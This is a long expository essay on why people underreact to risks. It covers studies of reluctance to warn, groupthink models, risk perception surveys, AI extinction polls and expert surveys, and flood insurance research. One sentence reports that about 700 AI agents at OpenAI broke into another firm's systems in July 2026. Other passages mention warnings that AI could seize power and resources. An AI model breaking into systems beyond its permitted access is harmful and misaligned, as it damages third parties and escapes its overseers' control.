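When everyone in a group is waiting, one person who speaks up could change what all the others believe. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on why people might keep quiet.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a new, extremely dangerous virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people, but if it never came, the money would be wasted. If the virus killed two million people, and each life is valued at the earlier round figure of $10 million, the cost-loss rule favors buying the vaccine at any probability above 0.05%, a hundredth of the stated risk.

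Half the participants read that the public would know who had given the warning, and the other half read that they themselves would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who would be named rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 on average, compared with 5.25 for the anonymous group. Concern about blame was 4.12 among those who would be named and 2.90 in the anonymous group. The fear of blame therefore had a clear but moderate effect, and even people who would be named leaned slightly toward giving the warning.

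Another study compared two storms with nearly the same expected number of deaths. One had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the other a 99% chance of killing one million. Participants worried more about blame when the storm was unlikely. They also said they were more willing, by about 0.4 points, to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity with either storm.

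Caviola and colleagues argue that people worry most about warning of unlikely dangers because those warnings will probably seem wrong later. But the unlikely storm in the experiment was also a hundred times deadlier, so some participants may have worried about sounding melodramatic, regardless of the storm's probability. The storms had to differ in both probability and death toll to keep the expected deaths equal. Another experiment could keep the death toll the same and vary only the probability.

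The pattern also appeared among people with more responsibility. In a study of 498 elected local officials, the danger was a loss of revenue for their town. The officials favored anonymity more when the loss was large but unlikely, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Other samples included AI researchers and legal experts.

Participants had some reason to fear blame. Observers thought a warning had been less justified when the danger didn't occur than when it did, and judges and lawyers made the same distinction. This is outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. However, these ratings don't show whether warners estimate the blame correctly. To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with warners' predictions of them. Warners may well expect too much blame, at least if they explain themselves. Observers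 were kinder to a warner who had said that the danger was unlikely but still worth addressing, which suggests that observers sometimes blame warners for predictions they never made.

### Wrong 19 times in 20

Someone who warns of a danger that has a 5% chance of happening will look wrong 19 times in 20, even if she was right to give the warning. Suppose she warns of 20 unrelated dangers of this kind over her career, and each precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100 if the danger occurred. People who always take her advice will spend $20 and avoid $100 in losses on average. But there is a 36% chance that none of the dangers will occur and she will seem to have been wrong every time.

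Now suppose she cares only about her reputation. She loses an amount B each time she looks wrong and gains G each time she looks right, so she benefits on average from giving a warning when the danger's probability exceeds B/(B + G). If B and G are equal, that threshold is 50%. The community would want to hear about any danger above its own threshold of 1%, but she will keep quiet about those between 1% and 50%. She would mention a 5% danger only if G were more than 19 times B.

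In practice, her incentive to warn may be even weaker. If a precaution prevents the danger from appearing, she will look wrong even in the one case out of 20 where she was right. If she stays silent and the disaster happens, she may lose nothing, because nobody knows she saw it coming.

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, makes a related complaint about research on cold fusion. Scientists risk their reputations by taking a dismissed idea seriously, even though wrongly dismissing it could do much more harm than wrongly pursuing it. Price also discusses emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Doctors' reputations there don't suffer when a test finds nothing, because ordering such tests is part of their job.

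This argument could also excuse a crank, who can always say that the disasters he predicted were only 5% likely. The essay *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* acknowledges this problem and proposes recording and scoring people's predictions. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* advises listeners to estimate the probability of the danger and ask whether it is high enough to justify precautions.

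Listeners would need many failed warnings to identify the crank from his record. Suppose the dangers he calls 5% likely really have a 0.1% chance. His warning is then only 1.05 times as likely to come to nothing as one from an honest and accurate warner, so a single failure is almost no evidence against him. If 20 warnings in a row come to nothing, the ratio is 2.7, and after 60 it is about 20, but few people ever give 60 comparable warnings. For rare dangers, listeners therefore mostly have to judge the warner's reasons, and it would be a mistake to dismiss someone after two or three quiet years.

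### Imaginary warnings and real ones

The participants in *Crying wolf*, including the elected officials, only said what they would do in hypothetical situations. Those who agreed to give up a quarter of a month's income did not have to pay it. An official deciding whether to issue a real warning may have a legal duty to warn, an employer who forbids it, or colleagues who will remember the warning for years, and these could make the fear of blame matter more or less than it does on a questionnaire.

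The virus scenario gave participants the probability, whereas a real expert may doubt her own figure of 5% and keep quiet for that reason alone. The scenario also specified that decision-makers would take even an anonymous warning seriously. In practice, people may give more weight to a warning from an expert whose name and record they can check, so an expert who wants to be heard may have a reason to warn under her own name.

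Interviews suggest that professionals have this fear outside such scenarios too. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) quotes working forecasters, one of whom spoke of "a reputational cost of being wrong". Another said that people blame the forecast when it is too low and some demand is lost as a result, even though forecasts always contain some error. However, these forecasters mostly predict routine demand, which gives them many chances to be right. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a third of the cancer-ward staff interviewed feared that raising safety concerns would have bad consequences, such as a reputation for being difficult. Several others had stopped speaking up because it had changed nothing before. Anonymity would help with the fear of a bad reputation, but not with the belief that nobody will act.

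Scenarios and interviews cannot show how many useful warnings people have suppressed, because a withheld warning usually leaves no record. Official inquiries are also limited, since investigators mostly learn about engineers and officials who did speak up.

### When one person's denial encourages another's

People in a group might also ignore a warning because facing it has become more painful. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models this mathematically. Members of a group all receive the same news about a joint project. Each can accept bad news or deny it, and then decides whether to keep working on the project. As in the theories of comforting beliefs described earlier, denial makes people feel better now but can lead them to make bad decisions. Bénabou adds that the appeal of denial to each member depends on how the other members' denial affects them.

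If other people's denial harms you, it makes the bad news worse, so you have more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. If other people's denial helps you, the news becomes less bad and easier to accept. In the model, each member's payoff from the project is

θ × [α × (own effort) + (1 − α) × (average effort of the others)].

Effort is 1 for someone who keeps working and 0 for someone who stops. The project's value, θ, is high after good news and low after bad news, and 1 − α measures how much each member depends on the others. When θ is negative after bad news, denial is contagious because everyone who keeps working does damage.

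In a made-up example, ten partners are building cabins beside a river. When all of them build, each gains 4 if the site is safe and loses 8 if it is dangerous. A fifth of each partner's result depends on his own building and the rest on what the others do, and building takes 0.5 in effort. Surveys of such sites are reassuring 90% of the time. Looking forward to a gain, or dreading a loss, counts 0.4 times as much as the gain or loss itself. Then a survey finds that the site is dangerous.

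Suppose first that the other nine partners accept the survey and stop. If the tenth also accepts it, he loses nothing. If he denies it and builds, he spends 0.5 in effort and eventually loses 1.6. He enjoys expecting a gain of 4, which is worth 1.6 to him, but he still ends up 0.5 worse off, so he does better to accept the survey.

Now suppose that the other nine partners deny the survey and keep building. A partner who accepts it will lose 6.4 because of them, and his dread of that loss adds another 2.6, for a total of about 9. If he joins them, he eventually loses 8, plus 0.5 in effort, but he can be hopeful in the meantime. He knows that partners like him tend to forget bad surveys, so he doesn't quite trust his optimism and expects an average gain of 2.8. Looking forward to that gain is worth 1.1 to him, so his total loss is about 7.4, and denial is now the better choice.

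The same ten people could therefore respond to the same survey in two stable ways. If they all accept it, they lose nothing, and if they all deny it, each ends up about 7.4 worse off. No partner can escape the second outcome by accepting the survey alone. In the earlier levee example, people chose denial because their own votes hardly mattered. Here, partners also choose it because the damage the others are doing makes the truth harder to bear.

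Denial limits its own spread when it helps other people. Volunteers who overrate their chance of saving a levee may keep filling sandbags for longer, which makes everyone else safer and gives them less reason to deny the danger. Bénabou expects harmful denial to be most common where people's outcomes depend heavily on one another and they can't easily leave. In such groups, *worse* news can even push people who had been realistic into denial. He also expects subordinates to adopt their leaders' attitude to bad news, because leaders' mistakes affect subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes affect leaders.

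The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of thinking at the level of a firm or a market. He cited research by Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues on managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Compared with real estate lawyers and with analysts who covered other industries, these managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market and slower to sell when prices fell. They seem to have believed in the market, since they risked their own money. But this doesn't show that they got the belief from one another, or that their colleagues' mistakes made it more attractive.

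Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether wishful beliefs spread. *People only pay attention to new information when they want to* (2021) describes an experiment that paired people whose IQ test scores were both in the top half or both in the bottom half. Participants who doubted they were in the top half became more optimistic when their partner was more optimistic. Some of this may be sound reasoning, because the partner's opinion was real evidence about their shared result. In *Are Biases Contagious?*, Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) found that conversation reduced motivated beliefs even among like-minded people, unless they had already seen a range of outside opinions.

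People can also be overconfident about their own group. Cacault and Grieder (2015), in *We Are The Champions!*, randomly assigned people to groups and asked them how well the other members had done on an intelligence test. People overrated their own group and gave more weight to good news about it than to bad news. Overconfidence sometimes helps teammates. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, used easy quizzes to raise people's confidence in their own ability, and found that overconfident people worked harder and their teams earned more.

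None of these experiments tests Bénabou's main prediction, that the same person will resist bad news more when a partner's denial harms her than when it helps her. Researchers could test it by giving pairs the same bad news and deciding at random whether one partner's overconfidence loses or earns the other money.

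## Surveys of how people judge dangers, including AI

Experiments can show that a wish or a habit affects people's judgment, but they can't show whether people in general worry too little. To learn that, researchers have to survey many people about real dangers. The answers vary greatly from one danger to another.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate long lists of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. People rated how risky each hazard was and qualities such as whether it is new, whether people exposed to it can control it, and whether it can kill many people at once. Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) includes a study of 81 hazards and 18 such qualities.

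The researchers averaged the ratings to give each hazard one score for each quality. Many of these scores were correlated. For example, hazards that people thought hard to control were often also thought likely to be fatal. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying ones, called factors, while keeping most of the differences between hazards. Slovic found two main factors. Dread combines a lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential to kill many people at once, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity combines being new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles low on both. Handguns scored high only on dread, and caffeine only on unfamiliarity.

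Dread was the better predictor of how people judged hazards. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

Death tolls were a much poorer guide. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards and motor vehicles second, while a group of risk experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th. Yet the League members typically estimated that nuclear power killed about 20 people a year and motor vehicles 28,000. They expected nuclear power to kill about a hundred times as many people in an especially bad year, but that would still be far fewer than died on the roads.

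These rankings aren't necessarily mistaken, since people may reasonably object more to a risk a company imposes on them than to one they take by driving to work. It is harder to defend paying almost as much to avoid a tiny chance of something frightening as to avoid a near certainty of it. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless shock. The median answer was $10 for a 99% chance of a shock and $7 for a 1% chance. If avoiding a certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance is worth about 10 cents, so the students' $7 was roughly 70 times too much. Students were much more sensitive to the odds when they stood to lose $20, offering $18 to avoid a 99% chance and $1 to avoid a 1% chance.

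Dread can also cause deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the next year. Fear may not explain all of these deaths, since some people may have driven to avoid airport queues.

People don't ignore danger in general, but they can worry too little about hazards they don't dread. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked X-rays 22nd for risk, while experts ranked them seventh.

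### Liking a technology

Slovic and his colleagues also noticed that the more useful people thought a technology was, the less risky they tended to think it was. One might expect the opposite pattern among actual technologies, because people usually put up with a dangerous technology only if it is very useful. The researchers explained these judgments by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their general feeling about it.

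*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane and colleagues, 2000) tested whether people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. Participants were told about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, and then asked to judge the other. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to judge the risks to be smaller. In another experiment, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger link between benefits they judged high and risks they judged low, as one would expect if they relied on feeling when they had no time to think.

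The affect heuristic differs from wishful thinking because a person can use it without wanting any particular answer. Someone who loves the river may think it safe for the same reason she thinks it beautiful. The heuristic can also make people too afraid, since someone who finds a technology repellent will tend to overrate its dangers and overlook its benefits. But some of the experimental effect could come from sensible inference. A participant who learns that nuclear power is very useful may assume that engineers have worked hard to make it safe.

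### Climate change and group loyalty

*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (Kahan et al., 2012) reports a survey of 1,540 American adults, who answered questions on science and mathematics and rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. People who scored higher on the questions were, if anything, slightly less concerned, contrary to the common assumption that the public would worry more if it understood the science better.

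That small average combined two opposite trends. Kahan's team had also asked about people's values. People who knew more science were slightly more concerned if they favored equality and collective responsibility, but less concerned if they favored established authority and individual self-reliance. The two groups therefore disagreed most among the members who knew the most science.

Kahan's explanation, which he calls cultural cognition, is that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of the groups they belong to. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it, so agreeing with them may serve her better than being right. The voter in the earlier levee example faced the same kind of choice, except that she gained peace of mind instead of approval. Kahan later tried to test this idea with experiments on motivated numeracy.

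The survey by itself doesn't show that people wanted to fit in. Suppose two people both start by giving serious climate danger a 50% chance, but read different magazines. Each article in one magazine multiplies its reader's odds of danger by 1.3, and each article in the other divides them by 1.3. After one article, the readers are at 57% and 43%. After ten, they are at 93% and 7%. Neither reader wanted a particular answer, but both trusted their magazine and read a lot. People who do well on science tests probably read more than most, so trusting different sources could also produce the pattern that Kahan's team found.

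Wishful thinking may still have led each reader to pick that magazine, or to make no allowance for the stories it left out. A survey taken at one time can't settle this, because it shows which beliefs go with which values but not why. Even a simple correlation can mislead. If the owners of expensive riverside houses say they are unlikely to suffer flood damage, they may be in denial because they have so much to lose, or they may have used their money to build flood barriers.

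### How bad would extinction be?

The cost-loss rule requires an estimate of the loss as well as the probability, and people may disagree about how bad a disaster would be even if they agree about the odds. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that has three possible outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone.

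Nearly everyone ranks no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as worse, and extinction as worst. Schubert and his colleagues asked whether the difference is greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Only about a quarter of people chose the last two. Most also said that humanity should try to prevent extinction, but they didn't think it was uniquely bad.

If only deaths count, this majority is right. In a population of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. The second step can be the greater one only if one also counts what the survivors and their descendants would have done. When the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, nearly half thought the step to extinction was the greater one. About three quarters thought so when they read that humanity would otherwise have a very long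 and very good future.

For a person who cares only about people alive today, extinction is a quarter worse than the loss of 80% of humanity, so she isn't underreacting if she judges it that way. But the large shift in answers when the story mentioned the future suggests that many people do care about the future and hadn't thought of it. They could underrate the loss from an existential risk without doubting the danger or engaging in wishful thinking.

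### American opinion about AI

The danger that some AI researchers now describe has most of the qualities Slovic associated with fear. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned of superhuman systems that could acquire "real power and resources". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. A new, hard-to-observe and uncontrollable technology that could kill everyone ought to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic's findings suggest that many people would fear it whether the danger is large or small.

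Polls find widespread fear, although the amount depends on the question. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. In September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 Americans how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

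Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably be concerned and call the risk moderate, but she shouldn't call it likely. She would count as worried in the two later polls and unworried in the first. The published accounts of these questions also give no time frame for the disaster, so one person may be thinking of the next ten years and another of the next thousand. The 53% figure shouldn't be read as the share of Americans who expect to die this way.

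Support for doing something about AI also varies with what people would have to give up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Public First poll, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that companies should pause its development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue because of the possible benefits, and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In a third poll, by YouGov for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

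In the Public First poll, 63% of people saw a moderate risk or worse and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. This may not be underreaction, because a precaution is worth taking only if it works. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Someone who believes China would carry on regardless may think an American pause would give up the benefits of AI and leave most of the danger in place.

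How much priority people give to the danger is harder to judge. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also rated the environment and the economy highly. People could rate everything as very important, so the poll doesn't show what they would sacrifice for safety. Asking them to divide a fixed budget among these aims would show more.

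So far, opinion about AI is less divided by party than opinion about climate change. In the Public First poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The gap was wider in the Associated Press poll, where about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If Kahan is right, politicians of one party would widen both gaps by adopting the issue as their own, most of all among people who know the most about AI.

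Public First also asked what people thought of warnings from the leaders of AI companies. About half thought the leaders believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. People in the second group could hear many more such warnings without becoming more worried. They would not necessarily be biased, because a warning carries no information if the speaker would give it whether or not the danger was real.

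### Before and after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another firm's systems. The share of Americans who saw a serious danger was 53% in the poll before this incident and 63% in the Public First poll after it. The increase may not reflect any change in opinion, because the later question set a lower bar and a different firm asked it.

Even a real increase would be hard to attribute to the incident. Public First began its poll on September 13, five days after Coxon resigned with a warning that spread around the world. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. People may have been reacting to the warnings, the hacking, or the amount of news coverage. They may also have calmed down by the winter. To measure the effect of such an event, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question before it, just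 after it, and some months later.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest source of expert opinion is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the results of the latest round. The researchers answered in December 2024, well before the incidents of the following years. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

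The median doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, which probably overstates how much more worried researchers became. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from one round number to the next. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred researchers had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

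Researchers disagree widely, for reasons discussed in a later section. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. A comment under his post argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policies. By the cost-loss rule, this is true of any precaution worth taking at 2%, but not of one with such large downsides that it becomes worthwhile only at 10%. People who think a long pause would cause many deaths by delaying medicine may put it in the latter category.

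Some researchers object to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The exact wording of the extinction question seems to matter little, because the average across three versions was 18.2%. Elsewhere in the survey, wording can matter a great deal. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for automating every *occupation*.

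The people who chose to reply may also be unrepresentative, even if different versions of a question get similar answers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. If researchers who put the danger at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they could make up 51% of the replies but only 34% of the researchers. Nobody knows whether this happened, and the bias could go the other way. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because AI Impacts found people through their publications and these companies now publish less.

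Other surveys give different numbers partly because they define disaster differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, either a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much. The study also recruited people who work on AI's risks and harms, and they may have chosen that work because they were worried. IDM mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. That figure is compatible with the AI Impacts median of 10%, because the latter includes disempowerment and has no time limit.

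In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was also 10%, so anyone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion will probably get the same figure. The models' answers varied far less than researchers' answers do. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

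### Are researchers more worried than the public?

The public seems at least as worried as the researchers. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most hopeful about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Among the American public, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

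Portfolio also describes a panel study in which the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts, so expecting faster progress doesn't explain the public's greater worry. People may dislike a technology they think will take their jobs and therefore judge its other risks to be greater, as the affect heuristic predicts. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. But this is another correlation, and someone with good reasons to expect mass unemployment may also have good reasons to expect other harms.

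There have been few surveys of researchers since the summer of 2026. In October the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). This is a little above the 34% in the AI Impacts survey, but the margin of error would be almost 10 points even for a random sample of that size, so the survey can't show whether the summer's events changed researchers' minds.

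### Extinction and present-day harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and then asked them how worried they were about different dangers.

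Whatever headlines they had read, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, so that one fear must displace another. However, people read only a few headlines on one occasion, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also can't show whether warnings about extinction use up lawmakers' limited time or take limited money from research on present harms.

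Researchers show a similar order of concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The gap widens when people name their main worry unprompted. Portfolio describes another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name disinformation first, since she sees disinformation every day.

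### Resignation

Using a chatbot is not a sign that a person is ignoring her own belief that AI may destroy humanity, though SmarterArticles finds it strange that most Americans say they believe this and still use AI. If she stops, she loses the chatbot's help without noticeably reducing the danger. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Like the voter in the levee example, she can't change the outcome alone, but she may differ from that voter in seeing the danger clearly and having given up.

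Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people for *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*. Most knew about at least some of the risks, such as manipulation and job losses, but felt unable to do anything. The researchers had expected people to deny the risks. One interviewee asked, "Why expend the effort?" Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who talked to the Associated Press about its poll, similarly said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

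These interviews can't show how common resignation is, because Meier and colleagues chose people who were convenient to reach. Even if seven of 13 randomly chosen people had been resigned, the true share could have been anywhere from about 25% to 81%. The researchers also had everyone read a story about an AI disaster, followed by a related newspaper headline. Afterwards, participants agreed less that AI is good for humanity and more that it needs stricter rules, but there was no comparison group, and participants may have guessed what the interviewers were looking for. Some of what Meier and colleagues count as bias may also not be bias. They cite a participant who expected AI mainly to benefit his or her work as an example of optimism bias, but the participant may well be right.

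More evidence of danger might persuade people who deny it, but it could make people who are resigned to it feel even more helpless. Pollsters could distinguish the two groups by asking people how likely they think a disaster is and whether they think they could do anything to make it less likely.

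## Field studies of what people do about known dangers

A survey can show how worried people are about a flood, but not whether they will pay to protect themselves from one. To find out, economists have studied insurance records, medical tests, investors' logins and house sales.

### Buying flood insurance after the flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage. Homeowners who want flood coverage usually buy a separate policy from a federal program and have to renew it every year. In the 1970s the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed about 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Many uninsured homeowners didn't know what insurance would cost, or even that they could buy it. People were much more likely to have a policy if they knew someone else who did.

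People also seem to buy more insurance after a disaster. The geographer Risa Palm found that about 22% of the California homeowners she surveyed had earthquake insurance before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, and about 37% had it four years later.

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) measured how long a flood increases the number of people with flood insurance. He used data on about 27 million yearly flood policies from 1990 to 2007, and compared the number of policies per person in each flooded community with the number in the year before the flood, allowing for statewide trends. The number was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

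Price changes don't explain this, because the program charges almost the same rates before and after a flood. New levees don't seem to explain the decline either, since engineers had finished most large flood-control projects by 1980, and the same rise and fall followed a second flood in the same community.

Residents also learned little from the floods that they couldn't have learned from existing records. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years, one of them in the last ten. A resident who knows the whole record puts the yearly risk at 10%, and another flood raises her estimate only to about 12% (six in 51). If her neighbor counts only the last ten years, the new flood doubles his estimate from 10% to 20%, and ten years later he stops counting it. Gallagher found that insurance purchases fit better with a model in which people count only recent years than with one in which they use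 the full record.

Flood insurance purchases may decline in the years after a flood because residents forget it or because newcomers never saw it. Purchases fell quickly in communities with growing populations but stayed high in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers account for some of the decline. If they accounted for all of it, flooding should have had a larger effect in counties that many people were moving into, but it did not. The insurance program reports only totals for each community, so Gallagher could not tell whether the people who gave up their policies had forgotten the flood or sold their houses.

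Some people bought flood insurance after seeing a flood on television. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their purchases by about a third as much as the flooded community did. Their purchases rose whether or not the two places had similar histories of flooding, although a flood in a similar town should tell people more about their own risk.

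Gallagher (2014) contrasts his findings on floods with an earlier study of a cancer cluster, in which homeowners responded much as Bayesian updating would predict. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, whereas the flood record covers decades. People may therefore handle evidence reasonably well when it arrives close together, but lose track of it when it is spread over a lifetime.

Gallagher notes that researchers can describe the same jump in insurance purchases as an overreaction after the disaster or an underreaction before it. To decide between them, we need to know how many people should have been insured all along.

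### Why people go without insurance

*The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (2024) cites estimates that more than two thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance. The study found that a flood disaster increased insurance take-up by about 7% the next year and that the effect disappeared within about five years.

Someone who declines flood insurance may have taken the danger into account. During the years Gallagher studied, the program set most premiums 30 to 40% above the damage it expected. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a $200,000 flood, the expected damage is $2,000 and the premium might be $2,700. Under the cost-loss rule, the owner shouldn't buy, because the premium is 1.35% of the loss (C/L) and the chance of a flood is only 1%. Insurance still makes sense for a family that a flood would ruin, but much less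 for one that could afford the repairs.

Price can't be the whole explanation, though. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) found that the share of Georgia households with flood insurance responded relatively little to its price between 1978 and 2010. More tellingly, Katherine Wagner (2022) found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones bought a policy, even though premiums were only about two thirds of the program's expected payouts. An uninsured owner of the house in the example would be turning down $2,000 in expected payouts for a premium of about $1,330.

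People seem to know something about their own risk. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) studied places where the law doesn't require flood insurance and found strong evidence of adverse selection, which means people whose risk is higher than their premium reflects are more likely to buy. Some of the uninsured may therefore have correctly judged that the policy was a bad deal for them.

Some people may go without insurance because they expect the government to rescue them, but most uninsured homeowners in Kunreuther's survey did not expect any federal aid. Carolyn Kousky and two colleagues later compared places that had received different amounts of disaster aid. Where households had received more in grants, people bought policies with lower limits the following year, but no fewer people bought insurance. Some of these households had to buy insurance as a condition of receiving aid, which could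 hide a tendency to go without it.

Distrust of insurers is harder to measure from sales records. The clearest evidence comes from rural India, where Shawn Cole and colleagues (2013) offered farmers insurance against poor rainfall and found signs that distrust of the seller and a lack of ready cash both reduced sales. Distrust might also deter American homeowners who have heard of insurers disputing claims, but we can't tell from the Indian results how many.

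Meyer and Kunreuther (2017), in *The Ostrich Paradox*, sort the remaining reasons for poor preparation into six biases:

| Bias | What people do | Example with floods |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Look only a short way ahead | Reject a flood barrier because of its upfront cost |
| Amnesia | Forget past disasters too quickly | Let a policy lapse |
| Optimism | Underestimate their own chance of harm | Think insurance too expensive for what it offers |
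| Inertia | Keep to the status quo or the default | Put off buying insurance |
| Simplification | Consider only a few of the relevant facts | Stay ignorant of the local flood risk |
| Herding | Copy what others do | Go without insurance because the neighbors do |

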